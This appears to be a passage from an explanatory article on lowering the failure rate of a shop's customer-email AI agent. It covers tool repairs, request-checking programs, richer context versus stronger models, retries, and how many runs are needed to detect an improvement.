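Having sorted the failures, the shop can start with two changes. It can repair the lookup tool, which would remove most of the timeouts. It can also add a step that lists the requests in each email and a program that checks that the agent has acted on all of them before it replies. If both changes and a corrected grader worked completely, the recorded failure rate could fall to about 1.6%.

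Better information may help more than a better model. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* varied the information, model and budget that agents received on four tasks, and reports that information had the largest effect on every task and clearly outranked the choice of model. The shop might therefore gain more by giving its agent the customer's order history than by paying for a stronger model, although four tasks can't establish a general rule.

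Switching to a new model can still help, but how much depends on the rest of the system. In Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka's study, a larger model produced better flight predictions on average, and the gain in one agent was more than twice that in the other two. The average gain was smaller than the run-to-run standard deviation, so comparing one run from each model would have favoured the smaller one 28% of the time.

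The team can also let the agent try again when a program detects a bad reply before it goes out. If failures were independent and the program caught all of them, a second attempt would cut a 10% failure rate to 1%. Retrying helps much less with inputs that usually fail. The two-request email fails 65% of the time, so both attempts would fail about 42% of the time. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka found that choosing the best rule-abiding result from three attempts reliably improved the flight predictions, although three attempts were too few to show which agent was better.

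Rewriting the whole prompt counts as a redesign if the team bases it on months of sorted failures and tests it against the old one. A redesign with a large effect is also easier to test than a small patch. Detecting a drop in failures from 10% to 2% takes about 135 runs per version, while detecting a drop from 10% to 7.5% takes about 2,000. The old control limits no longer apply after a redesign, so the team should leave the new version alone for several weeks to learn what an ordinary week looks like.
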